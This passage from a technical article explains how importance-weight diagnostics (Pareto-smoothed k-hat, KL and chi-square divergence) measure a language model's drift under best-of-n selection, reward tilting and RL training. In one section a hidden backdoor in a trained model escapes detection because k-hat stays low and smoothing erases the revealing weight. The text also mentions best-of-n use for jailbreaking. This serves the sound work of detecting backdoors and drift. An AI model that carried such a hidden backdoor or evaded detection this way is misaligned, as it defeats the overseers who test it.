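This is an exact power law with 1/k = θ/(θ − 1), so k = 1 − 1/θ. Since the mean of x under ν is θ, the mean of log ρ under ν is D(ν‖μ) = θ − 1 − log θ.

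| θ | k | D(ν‖μ), nats | e^D | Average base draws until one has a weight in the top tenth of ν |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 1.1 | 32 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 1.4 | 100 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 2.5 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.61 | 5.0 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 6.70 | 810 | 10 billion |

At θ = 3 the KL divergence is 0.9 nats, but the variance of the weights is infinite, and ESS/n tends to zero as the sample grows. For two normal distributions with equal variances and the same KL divergence, ESS/n would be about 0.17.

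The KL divergence does not capture this because log ρ(Y), for draws Y from ν, varies widely around its mean. At θ = 3 its standard deviation is 2 nats, more than twice the mean. A tenth of ν's probability mass is on points with weights above 33, which the base distribution produces on average once in 1,000 draws, and one percent is on points with weights above 3,300, which it produces once in a million.

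Vehtari and colleagues use this example in the 2017 version but give the target a rate of 1 and the proposal a rate of 1/3, which would cap every weight at 3. The labels are evidently swapped. The 2024 version gives the two distributions means of 1 and 1/3, which is the case θ = 3 on a different scale.

### Smoothing the largest weights

For n draws, PSIS treats the M largest weights as the tail, with

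M = min(n/5, 3√n),

rounded down. (The papers write S for the number of draws. M is a count here, not the weight cutoff used for coverage.) The tail therefore contains 20 of 100 weights, 94 of 1,000 or 300 of 10,000. For the fit to be consistent, M has to grow with n while M/n shrinks. Vehtari and colleagues chose the constants by experiment and found that the exact rule matters little. The threshold u is the largest weight outside the tail.

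The next step estimates k and σ with a method by Zhang and Stephens. If b = k/σ, then for a given b, the k with the highest likelihood is the average of log(1 + b(w − u)) over the tail weights w, so only b remains to be estimated. The method averages a grid of values for b according to their likelihood and a weak prior, then computes k from that average.

PSIS then pulls the result towards 0.5, as if ten more tail weights had suggested that value:

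k-hat = (M · k + 10 · 0.5)/(M + 10).

With 100 draws this turns an estimate of 0.8 into 0.7. With 10,000 draws it makes almost no difference.

The smoothing replaces the M tail weights with evenly spaced quantiles of the fitted curve. Counting from the smallest, the j-th becomes

u + (σ/k) · [(1 − (j − ½)/M)^(−k) − 1],

which is close to the value one would expect at that rank. PSIS lowers any result that exceeds the largest raw weight to that weight, which helps when the weights are leveling off near an upper limit. The other weights stay as they are, and the new set goes into the usual self-normalized estimate. In the 2017 version, the method warns the user if k-hat is above 0.7.

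In the exponential example with θ = 3 and 10,000 draws, the largest raw weight lies between about 90 and 700 in 80% of samples. But in 1% of samples it exceeds 3,300, which adds more than 0.33 to an average weight that should be 1. With the correct k and σ, smoothing would keep the largest weight from exceeding about 250.

Truncation, an older remedy that Edward Ionides proposed in 2008, lowers every weight above √n times the average weight to that limit. This also makes the variance finite, but it gives all the largest weights the same value. In the example, the limit would be about 100, and the average weight would be about 4% too low. When Vehtari and colleagues compared the methods for θ between 1.3 and 10, PSIS always had a smaller typical error than unmodified weights. Truncation did slightly better than PSIS only at θ = 2 with intermediate sample sizes.

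### How many draws a given shape requires

The 2024 version derives the error of PSIS from the theory of sums of heavy-tailed variables. A shorter argument using coverage gives the same rate. In n draws, the largest weight is typically near the t for which nμ(ρ > t) = 1, so it grows like n^k. The share of ν above that weight falls like (n^k)^(−(1−k)/k) = n^(−(1−k)). For k above ½, this missing share shrinks more slowly than the ordinary sampling error, n^(−½), so it determines how fast the estimate improves.

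Setting n^(−(1−k)) to one tenth gives the rule of thumb of Vehtari and colleagues for the minimum sample size,

n = 10^(1/(1−k)).

In the exponential example, 1/(1 − k) equals θ, so the rule gives 10^θ, the last column of the table. In general, the rule gives only an order of magnitude. Vehtari and colleagues call the 10 an ad hoc choice, based on a tolerated error of 10% and on their experiments.

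They also compare the rule with Chatterjee and Diaconis's e^D. For weights that follow a generalized Pareto distribution, both D and the logarithm of the rule's minimum sample size grow in proportion to 1/(1 − k) as k approaches 1. But the constants of proportionality differ, and because they multiply an exponent, the resulting sample sizes can be far apart. At θ = 10, e^D is 810, while the rule gives 10 billion draws.

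Solving the rule for k gives a warning threshold that depends on the sample size:

k-hat < 1 − 1/log₁₀ n.

The threshold is 0.5 for 100 draws, 0.67 for 1,000, 0.70 for about 2,000 and 0.75 for 10,000. The 2024 version warns when k-hat exceeds the smaller of this threshold and 0.7, so the fixed threshold of 2017 was too lenient for small samples. With 100 draws, the old warning appeared only when the fitted value exceeded 0.8.

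For large samples, the upper limit stays at 0.7 because above it the bias from reducing the largest weights exceeds the random error at any sample size. The standard error that the method reports measures only random error, so it understates the total error. Halving the error also takes ten times as many draws at k = 0.7, compared with four times as many for ordinary averages.

### What the simulations found

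Vehtari and colleagues ran the exponential example 1,000 times for each θ, with the number of draws n between 100 and 100,000, and measured how fast the squared error of PSIS fell as n grew. It fell like n^(−α), with α about 0.87 at k = 0.5 and about 0.6 at k = 0.7, whereas α would be 1 for direct draws from the target.

They included θ = 1.9 and θ = 2.1 because the variance of the weights is finite for the first and infinite for the second. The convergence rate showed no jump between them. The later theory agrees, giving α = 2 − 2k for k well above ½ (0.6 at k = 0.7) and α = 1 − 1/log n at k = ½ (0.87 for 2,000 draws). Earlier diagnostics tested whether the variance was finite, but k = 0.49 and k = 0.51 hardly differ at practical sample sizes.

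A test on real data supports the threshold of 0.7. Vehtari and colleagues fitted models that predicted the levels of 105 proteins in 283 breast cancer samples. To estimate how well each model would predict a sample left out of the fit, they reweighted the draws they already had, which took less than a minute, whereas refitting every model without each sample would have taken 125 days. Comparison with the true errors from actual refits showed that the reported errors were accurate for k-hat below 0.7 and too small above it. K-hat exceeded 0.7 in 352 of nearly 30,000 cases with a normal model, and in 53 with a model less sensitive to outliers. High values typically came from samples that had strongly influenced the fit.

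In another experiment, Vehtari and colleagues examined how k-hat changes as the sample grows, using three pairs of distributions on the real line. In each pair, the target has center 0 and scale 1, and the proposal has center 1.5 and scale 0.8. Their paper does not give the limiting k, but it can be derived from the densities.

| Target and proposal | k-hat, 100 draws | k-hat, large samples | Limiting k |
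|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, normal | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Student t with 20 and 21 degrees of freedom | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Student t with 7 and 8 degrees of freedom | 0.64 | −0.28 | 0.13 |

With 100 draws, the three cases look the same because the sample has not reached the region where they differ. With up to 100,000 draws they separate, but none of the estimates is close to its limit. The weights in the last case are not strictly bounded, although Vehtari and colleagues describe them that way. The ratio of the two densities levels off and then slowly rises again, but only in a region that the proposal reaches about once in two million draws. The weights in the experiment's samples therefore behave as if they were bounded, which would explain the negative value.

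K-hat describes the tail's shape near the largest sampled weights, which can differ greatly from its eventual shape. Vehtari and colleagues consider this an advantage, because the error of an estimate from n draws depends on the weights that n draws can produce.

### Bounded weights and log-normal weights

The distinction is especially important for language models. If answers have a maximum length, there are finitely many possible answers, so the weights have a maximum and follow no power law in the limit. Reading k literally, as an indicator of how many moments are finite, would then always be reassuring, because all of them are.

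Vehtari and colleagues show why it shouldn't be with an example in which the target is a normal distribution in many dimensions and the proposal is a Student t distribution, whose heavier tails guarantee bounded weights. With 10,000 draws, k-hat was negative in low dimensions but rose past 0, then 0.7, and eventually 1 as the number of dimensions grew. At 128 dimensions, only a few draws had weights noticeably above zero. At 1,024 dimensions, the bound on the weights is about 2 × 10⁷⁷, so no sample will ever come near it. Nor will a sample come near the largest weight in the toy language model with 500 two-way token choices.

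Long answers often have log weights close to normal. Suppose log ρ(X), for draws X from μ, is exactly normal with standard deviation s. Then D(ν‖μ) = s²/2, every moment of the weights is finite, and the limiting k is 0. The following calculation estimates the k-hat that a sample would give. It is not from the PSIS papers and has not been checked by simulation.

In a generalized Pareto tail, each time the tail probability falls by a factor of e, the gap between successive weights grows by a factor of e^k. We can use this to define a local k for any distribution, as the growth rate of the logarithm of that gap. Let z be the number of standard deviations above the mean, and let m(z) be the Mills ratio, which is the normal tail probability beyond z divided by the normal density at z. A small step dz lowers the logarithm of the tail probability by dz/m(z) and raises the weight, which is proportional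 to e^(sz), by an amount proportional to s · e^(sz) dz. The gap per e-fold fall is therefore proportional to e^(sz) m(z). Its logarithm changes at the rate s + m′(z)/m(z) per unit of z. Since m′(z) = z · m(z) − 1, multiplying by m(z) gives

local k = (s + z) m(z) − 1.

For large z this is roughly s/z, so it tends to 0. But z grows only like the square root of 2 log n, so it stays small in any practical sample. The table gives the local k at the threshold where the PSIS tail begins, which is z = 1.32 for 1,000 draws, 1.88 for 10,000 and 2.35 for 100,000.

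| D (nats) | 1,000 draws | 10,000 draws | 100,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 2.5 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 1.98 | 1.59 | 1.37 |
| 25 | 3.70 | 2.95 | 2.51 |

With 10,000 draws, the local k crosses 0.7 at a KL divergence of about 1.9 nats. In the middle of the fitted tail it crosses at about 2.3 nats, so the warning should appear near 2 nats. The standard large-sample formula gives the fitted shape a standard error from sampling noise of about (1 + k)/√M, or 0.1 for M = 300 tail weights. An error of that size moves the warning by about half a nat either way.

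The toy language model has D = 2.5, so k-hat should be near 1 for 1,000 base answers, which is a clear warning, and close to the threshold even for 100,000. In the example of 100 coin tosses, where D is 8.2, k-hat should be about 2 for 1,000 draws.

Unlike the effective sample size, k-hat has no ceiling set by the number of draws. With 1,000 base answers, the effective sample size could hardly distinguish toy answers of 5,000 tokens from ones of 50,000, but the local k is 3.7 for the first and about 12 for the second. However, converting such a value into a KL divergence requires assuming that the log weights stay normal far beyond the sampled range. Under that assumption, it is simpler and less noisy to compute s²/2, where s is the standard deviation of all the sampled log weights. The advantage of k-hat is that it describes the largest weights directly and needs no assumption about the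 rest.

A k-hat of about 0.67 corresponds to 0.9 nats in the exponential example but to nearly 2 nats for log-normal weights with 10,000 draws, so k-hat by itself does not measure distance. Comparisons between models also need the same number of draws, because k-hat falls as the sample grows for log-normal weights.

### Judging an approximation by its weights

Yao and colleagues have already used k-hat to warn that two distributions are too far apart. They study variational inference, which replaces a complicated Bayesian posterior with the closest member of a simpler family. The fitting procedure minimizes the KL divergence from the approximation to the posterior, but it can compute that divergence only up to an unknown constant, so the user can't tell from the minimized value whether even the best member of the family is close to the posterior.

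Yao and colleagues draw from the approximation, compute the weights that would turn it into the posterior, and fit the tail of those weights. They regard the approximation as close enough if k-hat is below 0.5, as imperfect but useful between 0.5 and 0.7, and as unreliable above 0.7. They recommend this check even to people who don't plan to reweight the draws, because they think an approximation whose draws can't be reweighted successfully is too far from the posterior to stand in for it.

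Multiplying all the weights by a constant doesn't change k-hat, so the unknown normalizing constant doesn't matter. Using different coordinates for the outputs doesn't change k-hat either, because it changes both densities by the same factor.

Yao and colleagues prove that simplifying the test by looking at a single feature of the output can only hide differences. The weight of a feature's value is the average of ρ over all the base distribution's outputs with that value, and averaging never turns a finite moment into an infinite one. The k for a single feature, such as one coordinate, is therefore at most the k for the whole output. In one of their examples, coordinates with very small k still had large estimation errors. For a language model, a low k-hat for the length of the answers would likewise be little evidence about their content.

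The full test can be too strict for some purposes. A high k-hat shows that the distributions differ, but any particular average may be almost the same under both. A variational approximation with a high k-hat may therefore still give good point estimates, so Yao and colleagues propose a separate check for point estimates.

In *An importance sampling approach for reliable and efficient inference*, Timonen, Siccha and colleagues (2022) use k-hat similarly for models built on differential equations. They sample with a fast, rough equation solver and compute weights from a more accurate one. If k-hat is below 0.7, they accept the rough solver's draws after reweighting. Otherwise they sample again with a better solver. They also increase the accurate solver's precision in steps and check that k-hat stabilizes.

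In both applications the sampled distribution is meant to approximate the target, and its errors tend to spread over many outputs. A rare and drastic change is harder to detect. Vehtari and colleagues acknowledge that one can construct cases where the tail looks thin in a small sample but is thick, citing an example from Chatterjee and Diaconis. They had not met such a case in their own simulations and applications, except in very small samples.

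The hidden backdoor, which training makes ten million times more likely, is one such case. A sample of 10,000 base answers almost never contains a backdoored one, so k-hat reflects only the ordinary answers. Smoothing can conceal the backdoor even when the sample does contain one. Suppose the ordinary weights vary by a few percent, with an exponential tail, and a single backdoored answer has a weight of 10 million. Fitting the 300 largest weights by maximum likelihood then gives a k-hat of about 0.55, too low for a warning, and smoothing replaces the weight of 10 million with a value of about 3. This makes the estimated averages more stable, but it erases the one weight that would have revealed the change. Anyone using PSIS to look for drift should therefore read the answers with the largest raw weights before smoothing them.

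## Readings for best-of-n selection and reward-tilted models

Best-of-n selection improves a language model's answers without changing the model. It draws n answers to a prompt from the base model, scores them with a reward function and keeps the highest-scoring one. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) note in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that developers use it as a simple alternative to training and to produce better answers to train on, and that attackers use it to jailbreak models. The selected answers follow a new distribution ν. Its weights have an exact formula, so we can calculate the divergences instead of estimating them.

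### The weights of the best of n answers

Suppose that no two answers have the same score and that each single answer is so improbable that we can treat the scores as continuous. Let U be the rank of an answer's score, meaning the share of base answers that score lower. For a draw from the base model, U is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of n draws has a rank of at most u only if all n draws do, which happens with probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's rank, and since the base density is 1, this is also the weight:

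ρ = nU^(n−1).

For n = 100, the weight is 100 at the very top, 37 at the 99th percentile and about 10⁻²⁸ for the median answer.

The KL divergence is the average of log ρ = log n + (n − 1) log U under ν. There Uⁿ is uniform, so log U averages −1/n. The chi-square divergence follows from averaging ρ² over the base model:

D(ν‖μ) = log n − 1 + 1/n, and 1 + χ² = n²/(2n − 1).

| n | D, nats | e^D | 1 + χ² | ESS as a share of base draws |
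|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 4.1 | 5.3 | 19% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 37 | 50 | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 370 | 500 | 0.2% |

For large n, e^D is about n/e and 1 + χ² is about n/2, so both sample sizes are proportional to n. Best-of-100 has a divergence of 3.62 nats and a 1 + χ² of about 50. With normally distributed log weights, the same divergence would give a 1 + χ² of about 1,400. The best-of-n value is much smaller because log ρ(Y), for draws Y from ν, has a standard deviation of just under 1 nat however large n is. The weights of the selected answers are spread almost evenly between 0 and n.

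The upper limit on the weights is useful for safety testing because it limits how rare a behavior can have been in the base model. Every selected answer is one of n base draws, so if best-of-n gives some kind of answer with probability h, the base model gives it with probability at least h/n. The hidden backdoor from the earlier sections, which went from one answer in a billion to one in a hundred, could not have come from best-of-100, because the base model would have had to produce it at least once in 10,000 answers.

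Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, gives matching formulas for several other divergences, including the reverse divergence D(μ‖ν) = n − 1 − log n, which is 94 nats for n = 100. This value is large because best-of-100 almost never returns an answer from the lower half of the base model's range. Selected answers are therefore useless for estimating what the base model does, although a moderate number of base answers is enough to estimate what selected answers are like.

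### When the KL formula is only an upper bound

Many papers have quoted log n − 1 + 1/n as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n. Beirami and colleagues prove that when the number of possible answers is finite, the formula is only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one of which scores higher. As n grows, best-of-n almost always returns the better answer. That answer's probability can at most double, from 1/2 to 1, so its weight can't exceed 2. The true divergence therefore never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit.

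An answer with base probability p takes up an interval of ranks of length p, and its weight is the average of nU^(n−1) over that interval. Averaging makes the weights more even, which can only lower the KL and chi-square divergences. The weight can't exceed 1/p, because the answer's probability under ν can't exceed 1.

The formula is accurate if even the most likely answers are rare. When no answer has a base probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ nats, which is 0.02 for n = 100 and δ = 10⁻⁶. Long free-form answers should easily meet this condition, but short factual ones often don't. If the highest-scoring answer has base probability p, the error grows like log(np) once n is well above 1/p. Beirami and colleagues tested Google's language model Gemma on a few prompts. For questions such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula's value was far too high even when n was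 about 20.

The paper proposes an estimate of the divergence that uses the base model's probability of the selected answer. The estimate is close to the formula when that probability is well below 1/n, and close to the logarithm of the inverse probability when it is well above 1/n. In tens of thousands of random examples, the estimate's average was never below the true divergence, but the paper does not prove that this always holds.

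Ties between scores also make the formula overestimate the divergence. Suppose the score is 1 if a program passes its tests and 0 if it fails, a fifth of base answers pass, and selection picks at random among the passing ones. For n = 100, nearly all selected answers pass and have a weight of 5, so the divergence is log 5, or 1.6 nats, while the formula gives 3.6. Mroueh shows that the formula remains an upper bound in such cases, as long as selection depends only on the answers' scores.

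A variant of best-of-n, called rewind-and-repeat, keeps drawing until an answer's score reaches a fixed threshold. If a base answer reaches the threshold with probability w, every accepted answer has weight 1/w. Then 1 + χ² and the average number of attempts both equal 1/w, which is exactly e^D, where D is the KL divergence.

Beirami and colleagues found an estimate of this divergence that requires only counting attempts. If the first accepted answer is the M-th, the estimate is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1), or zero if M is 1. The term 1/i appears only if the first i attempts fail, which has probability (1 − w)^i, so the expected value is the sum of (1 − w)^i/i over all i, which equals log(1/w), the true divergence. The estimate from one run is very noisy, but an outsider who can't see any probabilities could average many runs.

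### How the tail-shape estimate depends on the size of the sample

Here n is the number of answers that selection chooses from, so let S be the number of base draws available for reweighting. Pareto smoothing fits its curve to the largest 3√S or so of the weights. For best-of-n, the weights have an upper limit and are spread evenly just below it, so k-hat should approach −1 for very large S. For small S, the sampled weights look as if they have no upper limit. With n = 100 and S = 1,000, the tail consists of the top 9% of base answers, whose weights range from about 0.006 to the limit of 100.

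The k-hat values below are approximate. They come from fitting the Pareto curve to the exact distribution of the weights, without a simulation.

| Selection | Base draws S | Expected ESS | k-hat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 100 | 1,000 | 20 | 2.7 |
| Best of 100 | 4,000 | 80 | 0.7 |
| Best of 100 | 10,000 | 200 | −0.1 |
| Best of 1,000 | 100,000 | 200 | 2.7 |
| Best of 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | −0.1 |

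For best-of-100, k-hat turns negative at about 8,500 base draws. The first three rows use the same two distributions, so the change from a severe warning to none is due entirely to sample size.

The number of draws needed to bring k-hat down grows like n², because the tail covers a share 3/√S of the base answers and has to shrink to a few times 1/n before the upper limit can be detected. The number needed for accurate averages grows like n. In both rows with an ESS of 200, the average weight has a standard deviation of 7% around its true value of 1, but k-hat is −0.1 in one row and 2.7 in the other. For large n, k-hat can therefore be high even when reweighting is accurate.

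### Tilting a model towards reward

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty tries to find the distribution ν that maximizes

(average of r under ν) − β D(ν‖μ),

where r is the reward and β is the price of one nat of drift. The best possible ν has a simple form, which the alignment literature calls a tilted distribution:

ν*(x) = μ(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the average of exp(r/β) under μ. To check this, write out D(ν‖ν*) and rearrange. For every ν,

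(average of r under ν) − β D(ν‖μ) = β log Z − β D(ν‖ν*).

The last divergence is never negative and is zero only when ν = ν*, so ν* maximizes the objective. Trained models approximate this optimum with varying accuracy, so the figures below describe the optimum itself.

Suppose that the rewards of base answers are normally distributed with standard deviation s. Then log ρ = r/β − log Z is normal too, with standard deviation s/β. Tilting moves the average reward up by s²/β and leaves its spread unchanged, and the divergence is

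D = (s/β)²/2.

Eliminating β gives a gain of s√(2D), so a gain of g standard deviations requires a KL divergence of g²/2 nats. For three standard deviations this is 4.5 nats. e^4.5 is about 90, while 1 + χ² is e⁹, or about 8,100.

Ninety draws are too few here. Half of the tilted model's answers score at least three standard deviations above the base average, but the base model gives such an answer only about once in 740 attempts, so 89% of samples of 90 base answers contain none. Under ν, log ρ has a mean of 4.5 nats and a standard deviation of 3, so covering the target up to where log ρ is two standard deviations above its mean takes e^(4.5 + 6), or about 36,000 draws.

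The same identity shows that no other method can get the gain more cheaply. Since D(ν‖ν*) is never negative, the average reward under any ν is at most βD(ν‖μ) + β log Z. For normal rewards, β log Z is the base average plus s²/(2β), so the gain is at most βD + s²/(2β). This holds for every positive β, and choosing β = s/√(2D) gives

gain ≤ s√(2D).

Mroueh proves this for all sub-Gaussian rewards, meaning those whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, with s a constant that measures their width. The result helps explain why earlier experiments with both reinforcement learning and best-of-n found that reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. It also gives a lower bound on the drift when only the rewards are known. If training raises the average reward by 4s, the model must have moved at least 8 nats from the base model. Heavier tails weaken this conclusion,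 because a few very high rewards can then raise the average while adding little KL divergence.

Best-of-n can be compared with tilting by choosing β so that both reach the same average reward:

| n | Gain, in standard deviations | D, best-of-n | D, tilting | 1 + χ², best-of-n | 1 + χ², tilting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 5.3 | 11 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.62 | 3.14 | 50 | 540 |
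| 1,000 | 3.24 | 5.91 | 5.25 | 500 | 37,000 |

For the same gain in average reward, best-of-n drifts slightly further from the base model than tilting does by KL divergence, because tilting minimizes KL for a given gain. Tilting drifts much further by chi-square divergence, and the gap grows with n. This is because tilting moves the base model's reward distribution upwards without narrowing it, so some tilted answers have rewards that the base model rarely produces. At the gain of best-of-100, 16% of tilted answers score more than 3.5 standard deviations above the base average, compared with 2% of best-of-100 answers and about one in 4,300 base answers. With 10,000 base draws, k-hat would be about 0.9 for the tilted model and just below zero for best-of-100, which agrees with the chi-square ranking.

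A developer who controls only the KL divergence would therefore prefer the tilted model, even though it gives more answers of a kind that tests on the base model would almost never have found. This comparison assumes normally distributed rewards. If the reward's range is at most R, no weight of the tilted model exceeds exp(R/β), and the difference may be smaller.

### Soft best-of-n as importance sampling

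Nobody can sample directly from the tilted distribution, because Z is an average over all possible answers. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) gives an approximation that draws n answers from the base model and picks one at random, with the i-th answer's probability proportional to exp(r(Xᵢ)/β). This becomes ordinary best-of-n as β falls to zero and a plain draw from the base model as β grows.

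The selection probabilities are the weights of the self-normalized estimate, since exp(r/β) is the importance weight of the tilted distribution up to the constant Z. Let νₙ be the distribution of the selected answer. The average of any f under νₙ is the expected value of Jₙ(f), so the difference between the averages of f under νₙ and ν is the bias of the self-normalized estimate. By the results of Agapiou and colleagues, this bias is at most a constant times (1 + χ²)/n for bounded f.

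Verdun and colleagues bound the difference in KL divergence. The chance of picking an answer x depends on its own weight and on the weights of its n − 1 competitors, which average 1. Averaging over the competitors, and using the fact that the mean of an inverse is at least the inverse of the mean, they get

νₙ(x) ≥ ν(x) · n/(ρ(x) + n − 1).

Taking logarithms and averaging over ν gives

D(ν‖νₙ) ≤ log(1 + χ²(ν‖μ)/n).

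For the gain of three standard deviations, χ² is about 8,100, so guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.1 nats takes about 77,000 base answers for each answer returned. A hundred would be far too few, because the selected answer never scores higher than the best of them, and the average gain would therefore be at most 2.5 standard deviations.

For rewards between 0 and 1, the same paper turns the bound into a lower limit on β. With n draws and a tolerance of ε nats, a β of at least 1/log(1 + 4nε) is enough. A thousand draws and a tolerance of 0.1 nats allow a β as low as 0.17, and the number of draws needed to meet this condition grows exponentially in 1/β.

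The paper also claims that the total variation distance between νₙ and ν can't shrink faster than 1/√n. This conflicts with the bias bound, which implies that the distance shrinks like 1/n whenever χ² is finite. The 1/n rate occurs even in a model with only two possible answers. The upper bound on the KL divergence is still correct, but using it to choose n may lead to many more draws than necessary when the tolerance is small.

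The distance that matters for drift is the one from νₙ back to the base model. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, prove that it is never larger than that of the tilted target:

D(νₙ‖μ) ≤ D(ν‖μ) for every n.

Choosing β therefore sets a limit on drift that no number of draws can break. They also give a way to bound the drift from the weights alone. If λᵢ is the i-th weight divided by the sum of all n, compute

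D̂ = λ₁ log(nλ₁) + … + λₙ log(nλₙ),

which is the KL divergence of the normalized weights from equal weights. Its average over many sets of n draws is at least D(νₙ‖μ) and exceeds D(ν‖μ) by at most log 2. Neither statement assumes that the variance of the weights is finite. A numerical search suggests that the true maximum excess is nearer 0.15 nats.

Like the other diagnostics computed from n base draws, D̂ can't exceed log n, so it may be far below the divergence of the tilted target. This limit doesn't matter for the sampler, because choosing among n base answers can't produce a drift of more than log n either. D̂ is therefore an upper bound on the drift of soft best-of-n, but a poor measure of how far a model trained on the same reward has moved.

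Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, had earlier bounded the drift of soft best-of-n for rewards between 0 and R. As Phan and colleagues state it, the bound is

D(νₙ‖μ) ≤ log[ n / (1 + (n − 1) exp(−R/β)) ].

The fraction is the largest weight an answer can have, reached when it scores R and all its competitors score 0. The bound does not depend on how the base model distributes its answers over the range of rewards. Phan and colleagues tested both bounds on a model with eight possible answers, whose true drift they could compute. When they moved the high rewards from common answers to rare ones, the true drift rose sharply and the average of D̂ followed it closely, while the older bound stayed the same. In their experiments, averaging D̂ over 16 sets of draws was enough to give a reliable upper bound.

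### Choosing whole answers or parts of answers

The bound for soft best-of-n contains χ², which grows with the length of the answer. Verdun and colleagues study the simplest case, in which the base model draws m tokens independently and each token adds its own reward, so the tilted distribution tilts each token separately. If 1 + χ² is c for one token, it is c^m for the whole answer, and the number of answers that must be sampled grows exponentially with m. Their printed bound has (c − 1)^m where the product rule gives c^m − 1. For c below 2, the printed version would imply that long answers need fewer samples than short ones, but the exponential growth they describe is right.

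In the toy language model with 500 two-way token choices, c is 1.01. Under the corrected bound, getting within 0.1 nats of the target by choosing among whole answers requires about 1,400 answers, or 700,000 tokens. Choosing each token separately requires 50 candidates per position, or 25,000 tokens. For answers ten times as long, choosing token by token requires 2.5 million tokens, while choosing among whole answers requires about 10²⁶. However, choosing token by token requires scoring every candidate token, and for most rewards it isn't clear how to value a partial answer.

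In *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026) estimate the value of a partial answer as the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's possible completions. If these values are exact, tilting each step by its value gives the tilted distribution over whole answers. If r/β always lies between −B and B, simple rejection sampling takes at most e^(2B) proposals per step on average, so the average total is at most e^(2B) times the number of steps.

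That bound helps only if B stays the same as answers get longer. When each token adds to the reward, B grows with length, and e^(2B) is again exponential in length. The paper's main method therefore learns a separate acceptance level for each partial answer. In a test with a diffusion language model, it matched the reward of best-of-n with 20% to 40% fewer queries. These levels still have to be learned from the base model's own outputs, which may not include kinds of answers that the model almost never gives.

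Selecting one reasoning step at a time is a natural compromise between selecting tokens and selecting whole answers. Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, draw n candidates for the next step from a small, fast model and choose among them by soft best-of-n. The target is the tilted version of a larger model, so each candidate's weight is exp(r/β) times the larger model's probability of that step divided by the small model's. If the chosen candidate scores too low, they draw new ones from the larger model. The method reduced the time per answer by up to 28% on mathematics and science problems.

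For rewards between 0 and R, their theorem guarantees a KL divergence of at most ε from the tilted target, before the fallback to the larger model, if n is at least

[ (1 + χ²) exp(2R/β) − 1 ] / (e^ε − 1),

where χ² is the divergence of the larger model from the smaller one. If the two models differ as much per token as those in the toy example, 1 + χ² is 1.6 for a step of 50 tokens and 145 for an answer of 500. With β at half the reward range and a tolerance of 0.1 nats, the theorem asks for about 840 candidates in the first case and 75,000 in the second.

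### Small changes over long answers

Because KL divergence adds up over tokens, small changes matter more in longer answers. An average of 0.01 nats per token is about the effect of raising a token's probability from 50% to 57% when there is one alternative. Over 1,000 tokens, this adds up to 10 nats, which corresponds to e^10, or about 22,000, draws. If the log weights are roughly normal, their standard deviation is about 4.5 nats, so 22,000 base answers would cover only about half of the target. Going two standard deviations further takes around 170 million draws.

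| Answer length, tokens | D at 0.01 nats per token | e^D |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 22,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 3 × 10⁴³ |

The contribution per token varies within a real answer. It is close to zero where the base model is almost certain of the next token and training doesn't change that, and a few decisive tokens may account for most of the total. An average per token is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the length of the answer.

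For best-of-n over whole answers, the upper limit on drift doesn't depend on answer length. Best-of-100 drifts by at most 3.6 nats whether the answers have 10 tokens or 10,000, so the limit on average drift per token falls as answers get longer. When selection happens at every step, the limit on total drift grows with the number of steps. Choosing the best of 10 candidates at each of 20 reasoning steps requires only 200 candidate steps, but each choice can add up to 1.4 nats, for a total of up to 28. By the e^D rule, matching that much drift by reweighting whole base answers would require about 1.5 trillion of them.

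## What importance weights have shown in language-model training

Reinforcement learning produces importance weights for real language models as a by-product. At each step, a model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Writing answers is slow, so hardware sits idle if every update has to wait for fresh ones. Asynchronous training avoids this wait by having a second copy of the model, the sampler, keep writing answers with older parameters while the current model trains on answers already written. Mohajer Hamidi, Behdin and colleagues (2026), in *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)*, report a two- to threefold speedup.

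The update requires averages under the current model, ν, but the answers come from the sampler, which is therefore the base distribution, μ. Multiplying each answer's contribution by its weight ρ makes the update correct on average. When one answer has most of the weight, the model in effect learns from that answer alone.

These weights usually measure drift from a recent copy of the model, often only a few updates old. A model can stay close to each recent copy and still end up far from where it started, so applying the results to the original base model is an inference. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) come closer to a direct test in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. They trained small Qwen3 models for 40 steps, and in their main experiments the sampler kept its initial parameters unless a method deliberately refreshed them. Without a refresh,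 the weights compare the trained model with the model before training. However, the training run was very short and used only one kind of arithmetic puzzle.

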